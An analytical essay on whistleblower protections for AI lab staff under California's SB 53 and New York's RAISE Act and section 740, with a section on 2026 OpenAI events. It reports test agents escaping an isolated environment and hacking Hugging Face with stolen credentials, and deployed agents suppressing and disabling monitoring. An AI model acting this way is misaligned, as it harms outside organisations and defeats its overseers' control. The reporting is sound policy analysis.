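Suppose a specialist at an outside testing firm finds that a new model gives expert-level help with releasing a dangerous virus. Section 1107.1 does not cover the specialist, who is not the developer's employee, and it does not stop the developer from ending the firm's contract. If the developer has broken a law, section 1102.5 may protect the specialist from retaliation by the testing firm. It would not protect a freelance tester, although the institute thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but this right does not protect outsiders from retaliation, and a dangerous test result is not by itself an incident.

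An evaluator on the developer's own staff who gets the same result is in a much stronger position. Testing for such abilities is part of assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee. They could report to a manager or directly to the attorney general, even before the model's release, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes development and storage. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that the model's help could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that the information was not already public in a similar form. They would not need to prove that an attack was coming. Test records and a comparison with search engine results would help a great deal.

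An engineer who works on the company's billing software and sees those results in a shared document probably does not have the same protection. If the engineer emails the attorney general about the danger and loses their job, the company can argue that the engineer had no responsibility for critical safety incidents. Having a reasonable fear would not help. The engineer might find a breach of SB 53, such as the company ignoring a step in its published safety framework, and report that under section 1102.5. Otherwise, the practical course is to tell a colleague on the safety team, who could then report the danger with protection. Section 1107.1 does not protect that conversation, so the engineer would still be taking a risk.

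The engineer would be much safer reporting a lie. Suppose the company announces that it tested the model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, but the engineer knows it cancelled the tests. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Under section 1102.5, any employee, whatever their job, may report a suspected breach to a government agency or a superior, though they could not safely correct the claim in a newspaper. The company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but an employee who had reasonable cause to think otherwise stays protected even if that defence succeeds.

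### Chilson's objections

Chilson criticised the clause from the other side shortly before the bill passed, when its text already had the new definition of covered employees. He had heard people call SB 53 the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act", and he argued that employees could use the clause to block layoffs. He said an employee who expected to lose their job could file a whistleblower claim, obtain an injunction on very little evidence, and delay the decision for months, which would pressure companies to settle even weak claims.

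The law's text supports part of this. "Reasonable cause" is a low standard for a court order, and the order stays in force during an appeal. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law by punishing someone for a protected report, so filing a claim after receiving notice of a layoff would not be enough. Chilson proposed that the law require some initial evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, which it already seems to do. The law also lets companies discipline or dismiss employees for unrelated conduct while an order is in force.

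An employee could still file a report to protect themselves when rumours of layoffs begin, but they would benefit only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that SB 53 had been breached or that there was a catastrophic danger. The institute notes that all Californian employees who report illegal conduct already have the same burden of proof and access to injunctions. SB 53 extends those rules to a limited group of people reporting an unusually serious kind of danger, so it can add only modestly to whatever protection from layoffs employees could already gain by filing a report.

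Two of Chilson's remedies would do little harm to honest employees. Courts could hear appeals against these orders faster, and the law could limit the orders to employment matters such as pay and reinstatement, so that judges could not use them to direct how a company develops its models. Chilson also proposes making employees post a bond, or pay the other side's fees if their claims are clearly meritless. This would be more damaging, because few people would challenge a company worth billions if losing might mean paying its lawyers.

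Chilson also objected that the quarterly briefings would be a "discovery goldmine" for lawyers suing the company. If directors receive every internal report, a shareholder can later claim that they knew of a problem and ignored it. He expected companies to respond with defensive paperwork and no real improvement in safety. He wanted only important reports to reach the full board, and he wanted legal privilege to protect the summaries.

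This objection has more support in the text. The law does not let a company filter out trivial reports before a briefing. It exempts employees' reports from public records requests to the state, but it does not shield the company's own copies from a lawsuit. Still, much of the purpose of briefing directors is to create a record that they knew. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had asked for a way to bring concerns to the board, and directors who can later deny having heard a warning have less reason to act on it. An audit committee could sensibly sort the reports, as Chilson suggested, as long as the employee had not accused any of its members. Broad legal privilege would be harder to justify, because it could hide the company's response from the courts in the very cases where the company had ignored a warning that proved correct.

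## Transparency duties that give employees something to report

Employees who have no responsibility for catastrophic risk can safely report only breaches of law, so their protection depends on how much the law requires of their employer. The former employees had asked for both protection for staff who speak up and disclosure by the companies, and in SB 53 the disclosure duties strengthen the protection. If a company fails to publish or report something the act requires, any employee may report that violation to a government agency. Covered employees, who may also report dangers that break no law, gain too, because it is much easier to show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run than to show that its model could contribute to more than 50 deaths.

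### What developers must disclose

Each large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects listed by the California Legislature. These include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles models that get around oversight during internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

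A company's promises are public, but usually only its staff can see whether it keeps them. They know whether managers reviewed the safeguards before a release, or changed the company's practice without changing the document. The weakness of this duty is that each company writes its own rules. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard, so a company that makes vague promises gives its employees fewer violations to report.

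A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as a release, so a company could run a limited trial without publishing a report.

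An insider can see what the summary doesn't show, such as a worrying result that the company left out or an outside evaluation that lasted only a few days. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but an employee may know that a redaction instead hides something embarrassing. The company must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator following up a tip would know what to ask for.

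Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident for these reports is slightly narrower than the one in the Labor Code, which determines who is a covered employee. It includes only incidents involving frontier models, and it includes the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, while the Labor Code also includes theft that leads to property damage.

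The state keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so an outsider cannot tell a company that had no incidents from one that concealed them. An employee may know that an incident happened and when the company found out, which determines the reporting deadline. The office may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, even one in a guidance document. A developer that chooses this option and doesn't meet the standard violates SB 53, so an employee could report a breach of federal guidance that might otherwise have no legal force.

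The public sees even less of the risks from models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Almost no one except the people who carried out an assessment could notice that a summary understated the findings. Employees might also know that the company had made no assessment at all, which could breach its framework.

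Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The text does not limit this ban to official filings, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. A company can defend a statement that it made reasonably and in good faith, so a case may depend on what its managers knew at the time. Internal messages and test records are the obvious evidence of that, and staff know where to find them.

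Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. Staff at a smaller frontier developer have the same protection from retaliation if they report a false safety statement, but the state would need another law to fine the company.

### How the duties compare with SB 1047

*California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm O'Melveny, describes SB 53 as the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies comprehensively. SB 53 is much less comprehensive than the first attempt, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take particular measures to make a model safe. SB 53 mostly requires them to explain the measures they have chosen.

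| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Developers of covered models publish and follow a protocol detailed enough for a third party to check | Large frontier developers publish and follow a framework, with no minimum standard | Weakened |
| Outside audits | Developers hire an independent auditor every year | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Disappeared |
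| Shutdown capability | Developers must be able to shut a model down before they begin training it | No requirement | Disappeared |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Mostly weakened |
| Liability | The attorney general can sue over unsafe development or release | The attorney general can sue over missing disclosures, false statements and breaches of the company's own framework | Weakened |
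| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, if it causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Weakened, but easier to apply |

SB 53's maximum penalty is much smaller than SB 1047's, which would have been above $10 million for a first violation because the bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty even if nobody has been harmed. If a company today released a model without an approval that its framework required, as Kokotajlo said happened in India in 2022, it could be fined.

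Saunders and Kokotajlo's August 2024 letter to Newsom had praised several features of the earlier bill:

- **Survived:** companies may still redact sensitive information from what they publish, and the whistleblower clause still does not protect disclosures to the public.
- **Weakened:** companies must still show the public how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state can still hold them to their promises, but they have more freedom over what to promise and pay less for breaking their word. Employees can still warn the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, but only covered employees have that protection.

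None of these features disappeared outright, but the loss of audits still affects them. An auditor would have checked the company's public account against its conduct every year. Without one, that check depends largely on employees willing to report what they see.

### The missing risk tiers

Outsiders raised the first disputes over the new duties. Seven months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. The framework commits OpenAI to assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful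 manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI would place the model in one of three risk tiers and apply the matching safeguards.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It assigned no tiers in the documents it published with them. Instead, it reported evaluations under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the policy's highest level. The Midas Project says this policy includes no assessment of loss of control. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies could choose their own rules under SB 53 but then had to follow them.

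OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where OpenAI had tested the model and published a rating under another name. It is much less convincing for loss of control if, as the Midas Project says, the older policy doesn't assess that risk.

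The Midas Project could make this allegation without inside information because anyone can see that the tiers are missing. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI skipped the assessments or made them and kept the results private. Skipping them would breach the framework, and keeping the results private would breach the duty to publish a summary with each release. An OpenAI employee might know which had happened and could report either to the state. The allegation is not a legal finding, but if a court found a violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

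### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

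SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. State officials said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI announced the breach voluntarily on 21 July.

The text of the law largely supports the officials. Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion, and three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require at least one of these. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, requires no harm but excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so this exclusion might not have applied. But a model can escape without deceiving anyone, and the law also requires a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard to show for this escape.

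Later events at OpenAI seem closer to the fourth kind. Boone notes the company reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI also told the Office of Emergency Services.

A lower threshold alone would not have brought an early warning, because the 15-day period begins when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that for weeks beforehand OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If any employees noticed those signs, they could have warned the state before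 anyone outside knew of a problem. A covered employee would have needed reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe, while anyone else would have had to find a violation, for example if OpenAI's framework promised a level of isolation or monitoring that the tests lacked.

Pho reports that Wiener called it a mistake to replace SB 1047 with the narrower law. He seems to have meant Newsom's veto of the first bill more than his own drafting of the second, though he had agreed to the narrower text. SB 1047 probably would have come closer to covering the breach, because its reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that a break-in affecting five datasets did not qualify. SB 1047's duties to prepare safeguards and a means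 of shutdown before training were more relevant to what went wrong.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California on 21 August to amend SB 53, the first major AI developer to do so. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident as model behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

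This definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach and would remove the requirement of deaths or enormous damage. But it is too narrow to cover the agents that, according to the attorney general's complaint, gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself, because they attacked no third party. It also would not cover a false report to the Philadelphia police, which news reports attributed to an Anthropic model and which Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists among recent incidents.

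Even so, a requirement in SB 53 that developers monitor models in training would have helped whistleblowers without any change to the whistleblower clause, because any employee could have reported a failure to monitor.

No such amendment is known to have followed by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. In November, Newsom's administration proposed baseline safety standards, but these are a separate and broader idea. The state's annual review of SB 53's definitions may not fill the gap either, because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

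### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

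The lawsuit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, also describes it as an unfair competition case. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because it would be an unlawful practice.

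Bonta is asking for $2,500 per proven violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. That is a small fraction of SB 53's maximum, but the older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not mention. Xinhua reports that he also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He does not have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident.

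Two of his central allegations nevertheless resemble breaches of SB 53. He says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it broke its own policies. The first would be a breach if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and the second if the policies were part of the framework. In either case, an employee who had seen the evidence before July could have reported it to Bonta's office with legal protection.

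The investigation also supports the former employees' argument that regulators need insiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena powers had trouble learning what some employees presumably already knew.

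OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. But its opening paragraphs, which set out the main allegations, attribute the evidence to OpenAI's own admissions and discoveries by third parties, and none of it to a whistleblower.

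Four nonprofits brought a separate case that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. They too sued under the Unfair Competition Law and asked for court orders. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can seek.

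## New York's RAISE Act and its dropped whistleblower clause

New York will soon impose transparency duties much like California's, but it has no whistleblower clause written for AI staff. The bill for its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contained one for three months, but legislators removed it in June 2025, three days before they passed the bill, and never restored it. A New York employee who wants to report a dangerous model must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. For most staff, that law is at least as good as the removed clause, and in several ways it is better than California's SB 53.

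### Section 1422 of the March 2025 bill

Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member, introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a Senate version later that month. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers", companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models.

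Section 1422 forbade these developers and their contractors to stop employees from disclosing certain dangers, or to retaliate against those who disclosed them or threatened to. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", and the protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with limited human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

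The clause would have let employees report to the developer or to New York's attorney general. It would so have protected an engineer who warned a manager about a lawful but dangerous model, a protection SB 1047 had not offered.

The clause covered corporate officers and all employees, whatever their job. It also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who assessed, managed or addressed the risk of critical harm. Because the bill's definition of a contractor included companies, the clause as written would have protected an outside testing firm that lost its contract for warning the state. The clause did not mention former employees.

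The clause was narrower than SB 1047 in one respect, because it protected only reports of a risk of critical harm. Someone who reported that a developer had published a misleading safety protocol would have needed protection under another law, unless the deception also indicated such a risk.

An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for temporary or preliminary injunctive relief. The attorney general could also sue for up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money would go to the employee. The bill required developers to post notices of these rights where staff would see them. It also voided contract terms that waived liability for violating the bill, probably including severance agreements in which an employee gave up a retaliation claim.

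### Six days in June

The whistleblower clause was still in the bill on 3 June 2025. The New York State Senate's text from that day strengthened it by requiring developers to inform new staff of their rights when they were hired, and existing staff within 90 days. A new version replaced that text on 9 June, according to the legislative dates on Open States, and both houses passed the new version on 12 June. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, section 1422 covers penalties and no section protects employees. The annual outside audit and the rule against waivers were also gone.

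Bores explained the removal by saying his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). This legal argument is reasonable, but it does not explain the timing, because the Labor Law had not changed since 3 June, when the sponsors were still improving the clause. MultiState reports concerns about the cost and effectiveness of the audit requirement but no such complaint about the whistleblower clause, and it does not say who wanted the clause removed.

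Later accounts disagree about what happened to the clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the March 2026 amendments removed it. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* lists whistleblower protections among the provisions those amendments preserved. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) was accurate when it appeared in May 2025, but lawmakers dropped the clause a month later.

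The legislature had never passed a whistleblower clause, so the 2026 amendments had none to remove or preserve, and they did not add one. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original act and replaced it with ten sections, none of them about employees' rights. Section 1422 lets any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident to the state, but the act does not stop employers from dismissing employees who do so.

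### What section 740 of the Labor Law protects

Section 740 applies to private employers in every industry. Hochul signed an expansion of it in October 2021, and the change took effect in January 2022. Before then, an employee had to show that the employer had actually broken the law and, except in cases of health care fraud, that the violation endangered public health or safety. Now, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, an employee may report either what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a law, rule or regulation, or what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

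The "Right to Warn" letter said that whistleblower law lacked this second ground, but New York had adopted it more than two years earlier. The ground covers dangers short of catastrophe. As the Institute for Law & AI noted, significant harm to a single person can be enough.

The expansion also covered former employees and individual independent contractors who have no employees of their own. Retaliation now includes acts or threats that would damage a former employee's current or future work, such as trying to spoil their chances with a new employer. It also includes threatening to report someone to the immigration authorities, a concern for staff on work visas.

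Employees may report to a supervisor or to a public body. Nixon Peabody, another law firm, lists the public bodies as elected bodies, courts, law enforcement, and federal, state and local agencies and departments. The list does not include journalists or independent experts.

The main restriction is that employees must make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if:

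- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- they reasonably believe that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
- they reasonably believe that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm to anyone;
- they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

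The last exception would help many people in AI companies. If the managers who decide on a model's release have already received its test results and chosen to release it anyway, an employee has good grounds to go straight to the state. The first exception is less certain to help, because a model that could help someone make a weapon next year may be a serious danger but not an imminent one.

An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and may ask for a jury trial. The court can award compensation, lawyers' fees, pay in place of reinstatement and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can also award punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly.

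### What workers lost with the clause

| | Section 1422, dropped in June 2025 | Section 740, in force | SB 53, section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and officers; contractors, including firms, and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm | Current and former employees; individual independent contractors | Covered employees |
| Which dangers they may report | An unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The same kind of danger, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk |
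| Which breaches they may report | None as such | Any law, rule or regulation | SB 53 |
| Which officials they may tell | The state attorney general | Any public body | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Whether they must tell the employer first | No | Usually, with five exceptions | No |
| What the employer may not do | Prevent a report or retaliate | Retaliate | Prevent a report, including by contract, or retaliate |
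| Main remedies | Temporary or preliminary court orders; up to $10,000 if the attorney general sues | Damages, lawyers' fees, up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages | Temporary or preliminary court orders; lawyers' fees |

For a developer's direct employees in New York, Bores was largely right. Section 740 covers dangers that break no law as well as violations of regulations, and its remedies are much stronger. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the damage from the cyberattacks would fall far short of the thresholds in both section 1422 and SB 53. Under section 740, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the attacks would endanger public health or safety, and cutting off power or water could easily do that.

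Section 740 also offers better protection than SB 53 to the billing-software engineer who comes across alarming test results, because in New York protection doesn't depend on the engineer's job.

Dropping the clause mainly hurts people who work outside the developer. Section 740 covers reports about an employer's conduct, but a specialist at a testing firm who finds a dangerous capability wants to report the firm's client. Section 1422 addressed this by binding contractors as well as developers and by covering the developer's activities. The testing firm itself has no claim under section 740, because only individuals count as independent contractors, and an unpaid adviser may struggle to qualify as either an employee or a contractor. But a freelance tester hired directly by the developer probably has better protection in New York than in California.

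Employees also lost some protections when section 1422 was dropped. Under it, they could have gone straight to the attorney general without checking a list of exceptions, and the attorney general could have sued on their behalf. Its ban on preventing disclosures would probably have applied to confidentiality agreements. Section 740 forbids retaliation, and a court might treat a lawsuit over such an agreement as retaliation, but an employee could not count on that.

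The word "specific" could also matter. A small chance that a model will contribute to an enormous disaster, in a way nobody can yet describe, could strike an employee as an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm without being a "specific" danger. Purely financial harm, which section 1422 covered from $1 billion upwards, does not count as a danger to health or safety, though the employee could still report any illegality behind it.

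*Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post published on LessWrong in December 2025, also treated the loss as minor, but for a weaker reason. It argued that SB 53 and California's section 1102.5 already seemed to cover whistleblowers. But California's Labor Code would not normally help someone hired in New York under New York law. The dropped clause might have helped Californians most. The 3 June version applied to any frontier model operating even partly in New York, and it did not say where the employee had to work. An engineer in San Francisco without SB 53's protection could have tried to rely on it, although a court might well have refused to apply a New York statute to a job in California.

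### Hochul's rewrite and the December agreement

Hochul did not receive the bill until 9 December 2025, because New York legislators by custom wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it. She then proposed replacing the entire text with SB 53's, almost word for word, according to two people who had seen the proposal and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Axios confirmed the account from its own sources in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

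Copying all of SB 53 would have restored a whistleblower clause to New York's bill. Neither Lapowsky nor Axios reports that the proposal included one, and the negotiated law has none. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, separate from its rules for developers, so Hochul's staff could have copied the rules for developers without the whistleblower provisions.

The rewrite removed the bill's ban on releasing a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also capped fines at $1 million, where the legislature had set $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Companies got 15 days to report incidents, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. One of Lapowsky's sources described the governor's position as "Take it or leave it".

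The legislators did neither. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that, after an apparent stalemate, their leaders persuaded Hochul to strengthen her proposal. In the final text, they gained a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new state office with power to make rules. They did not recover the ban on unsafe releases or the larger fines.

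They also gave up the requirement that a company's safety protocol describe "reasonable" protections, which Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* had listed among the bill's main advances over SB 53. The same article pointed out that the legislature's threshold, which was based on how much a developer spent on computing power, would have covered developers with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Under the final law, such a company would have only the lighter duties of a frontier developer, however much it spent on training.

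Hochul signed the legislature's version on 19 December on the understanding that it would later pass a chapter amendment, a second bill making the changes a governor has negotiated in return for signing the first. No law requires the legislature to pass such a bill, but MultiState notes that no legislature has dared to break this kind of deal. The RAISE Act's amendment passed the Senate 58 to 1 in January and the Assembly in March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

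The original, stricter act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so it seems to have been nominally in force for eight days. The duties in the final version begin on 1 January 2027.

### How the final duties differ from California's

The two states require identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers less time to report a critical safety incident, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, though both states allow only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's 72 hours can also start before the company concludes that an incident occurred, once it learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. An employee who can show when managers first saw the warning signs could prove that a report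 was late.

The faster deadline would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because New York adopted California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature's June version had a broader definition, similar to SB 1047's, that might have covered the breach.

Large frontier developers in New York must also file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years and help pay for the office. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. The useful part for employees is the list of filers that the office must publish, which California does not have.

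The office may write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements. Cooley found no similar power in California's law. Section 740 protects reports of broken regulations as well as broken statutes, so each new rule would add to what New York employees could safely report. As in California, only the attorney general can sue over missing disclosures or frameworks that weren't followed, and only large developers can be fined for them. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

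### The campaign for and against the bill

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, Lapowsky reported. Leading the Future, a political spending group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Bores its first named target when he ran for Congress. Its first advertisement against him attacked the RAISE Act and appeared the week Hochul proposed her rewrite. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said the industry had spent millions of dollars on lobbying.

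One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the group had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions. Bores had recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser. Nobody has shown that the advertisement changed Hochul's mind, though its timing is suggestive, and AI companies were also openly asking for a law closer to SB 53.

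Some objections were about drafting. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark calling some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear". None of the reported objections was to the whistleblower clause, which had been dropped before most of the dispute began.

Former lab employees' role in supporting the RAISE Act is unclear. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, credits parents above all. It cites a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents and a coalition letter from November 2025, and names no former lab employee. But the group organised or signed these letters itself, so former employees may have written, testified or published articles separately.

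Bores argued that many AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, and that the bill would make those promises binding. Saunders and Kokotajlo had made the same argument for SB 1047, but Senator Wiener had too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Bores got it from them.

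## The 2026 OpenAI firings as a test of the protections

Nine months after SB 53's whistleblower clause took effect, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, who wrote that the company appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". He may be right in the everyday sense of the word, but SB 53 protects a narrower group and probably doesn't cover the conduct for which Korbak and Balesni believe they were fired.

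### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face breach or to contact with outside investigators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

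OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke or what information they mishandled. Nolan relays a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a serious interest in protecting it, which safety advocates share. William Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that weak security at OpenAI could let someone steal its most advanced models.

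On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies giving their side. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also denied leaking details of a new model to the news site The Information, and said its article had undermined their own work.

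Each had a different story about the dismissal:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. The letter describes him as consulting his managers and removing sensitive details before he shared anything. He said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies having done so.
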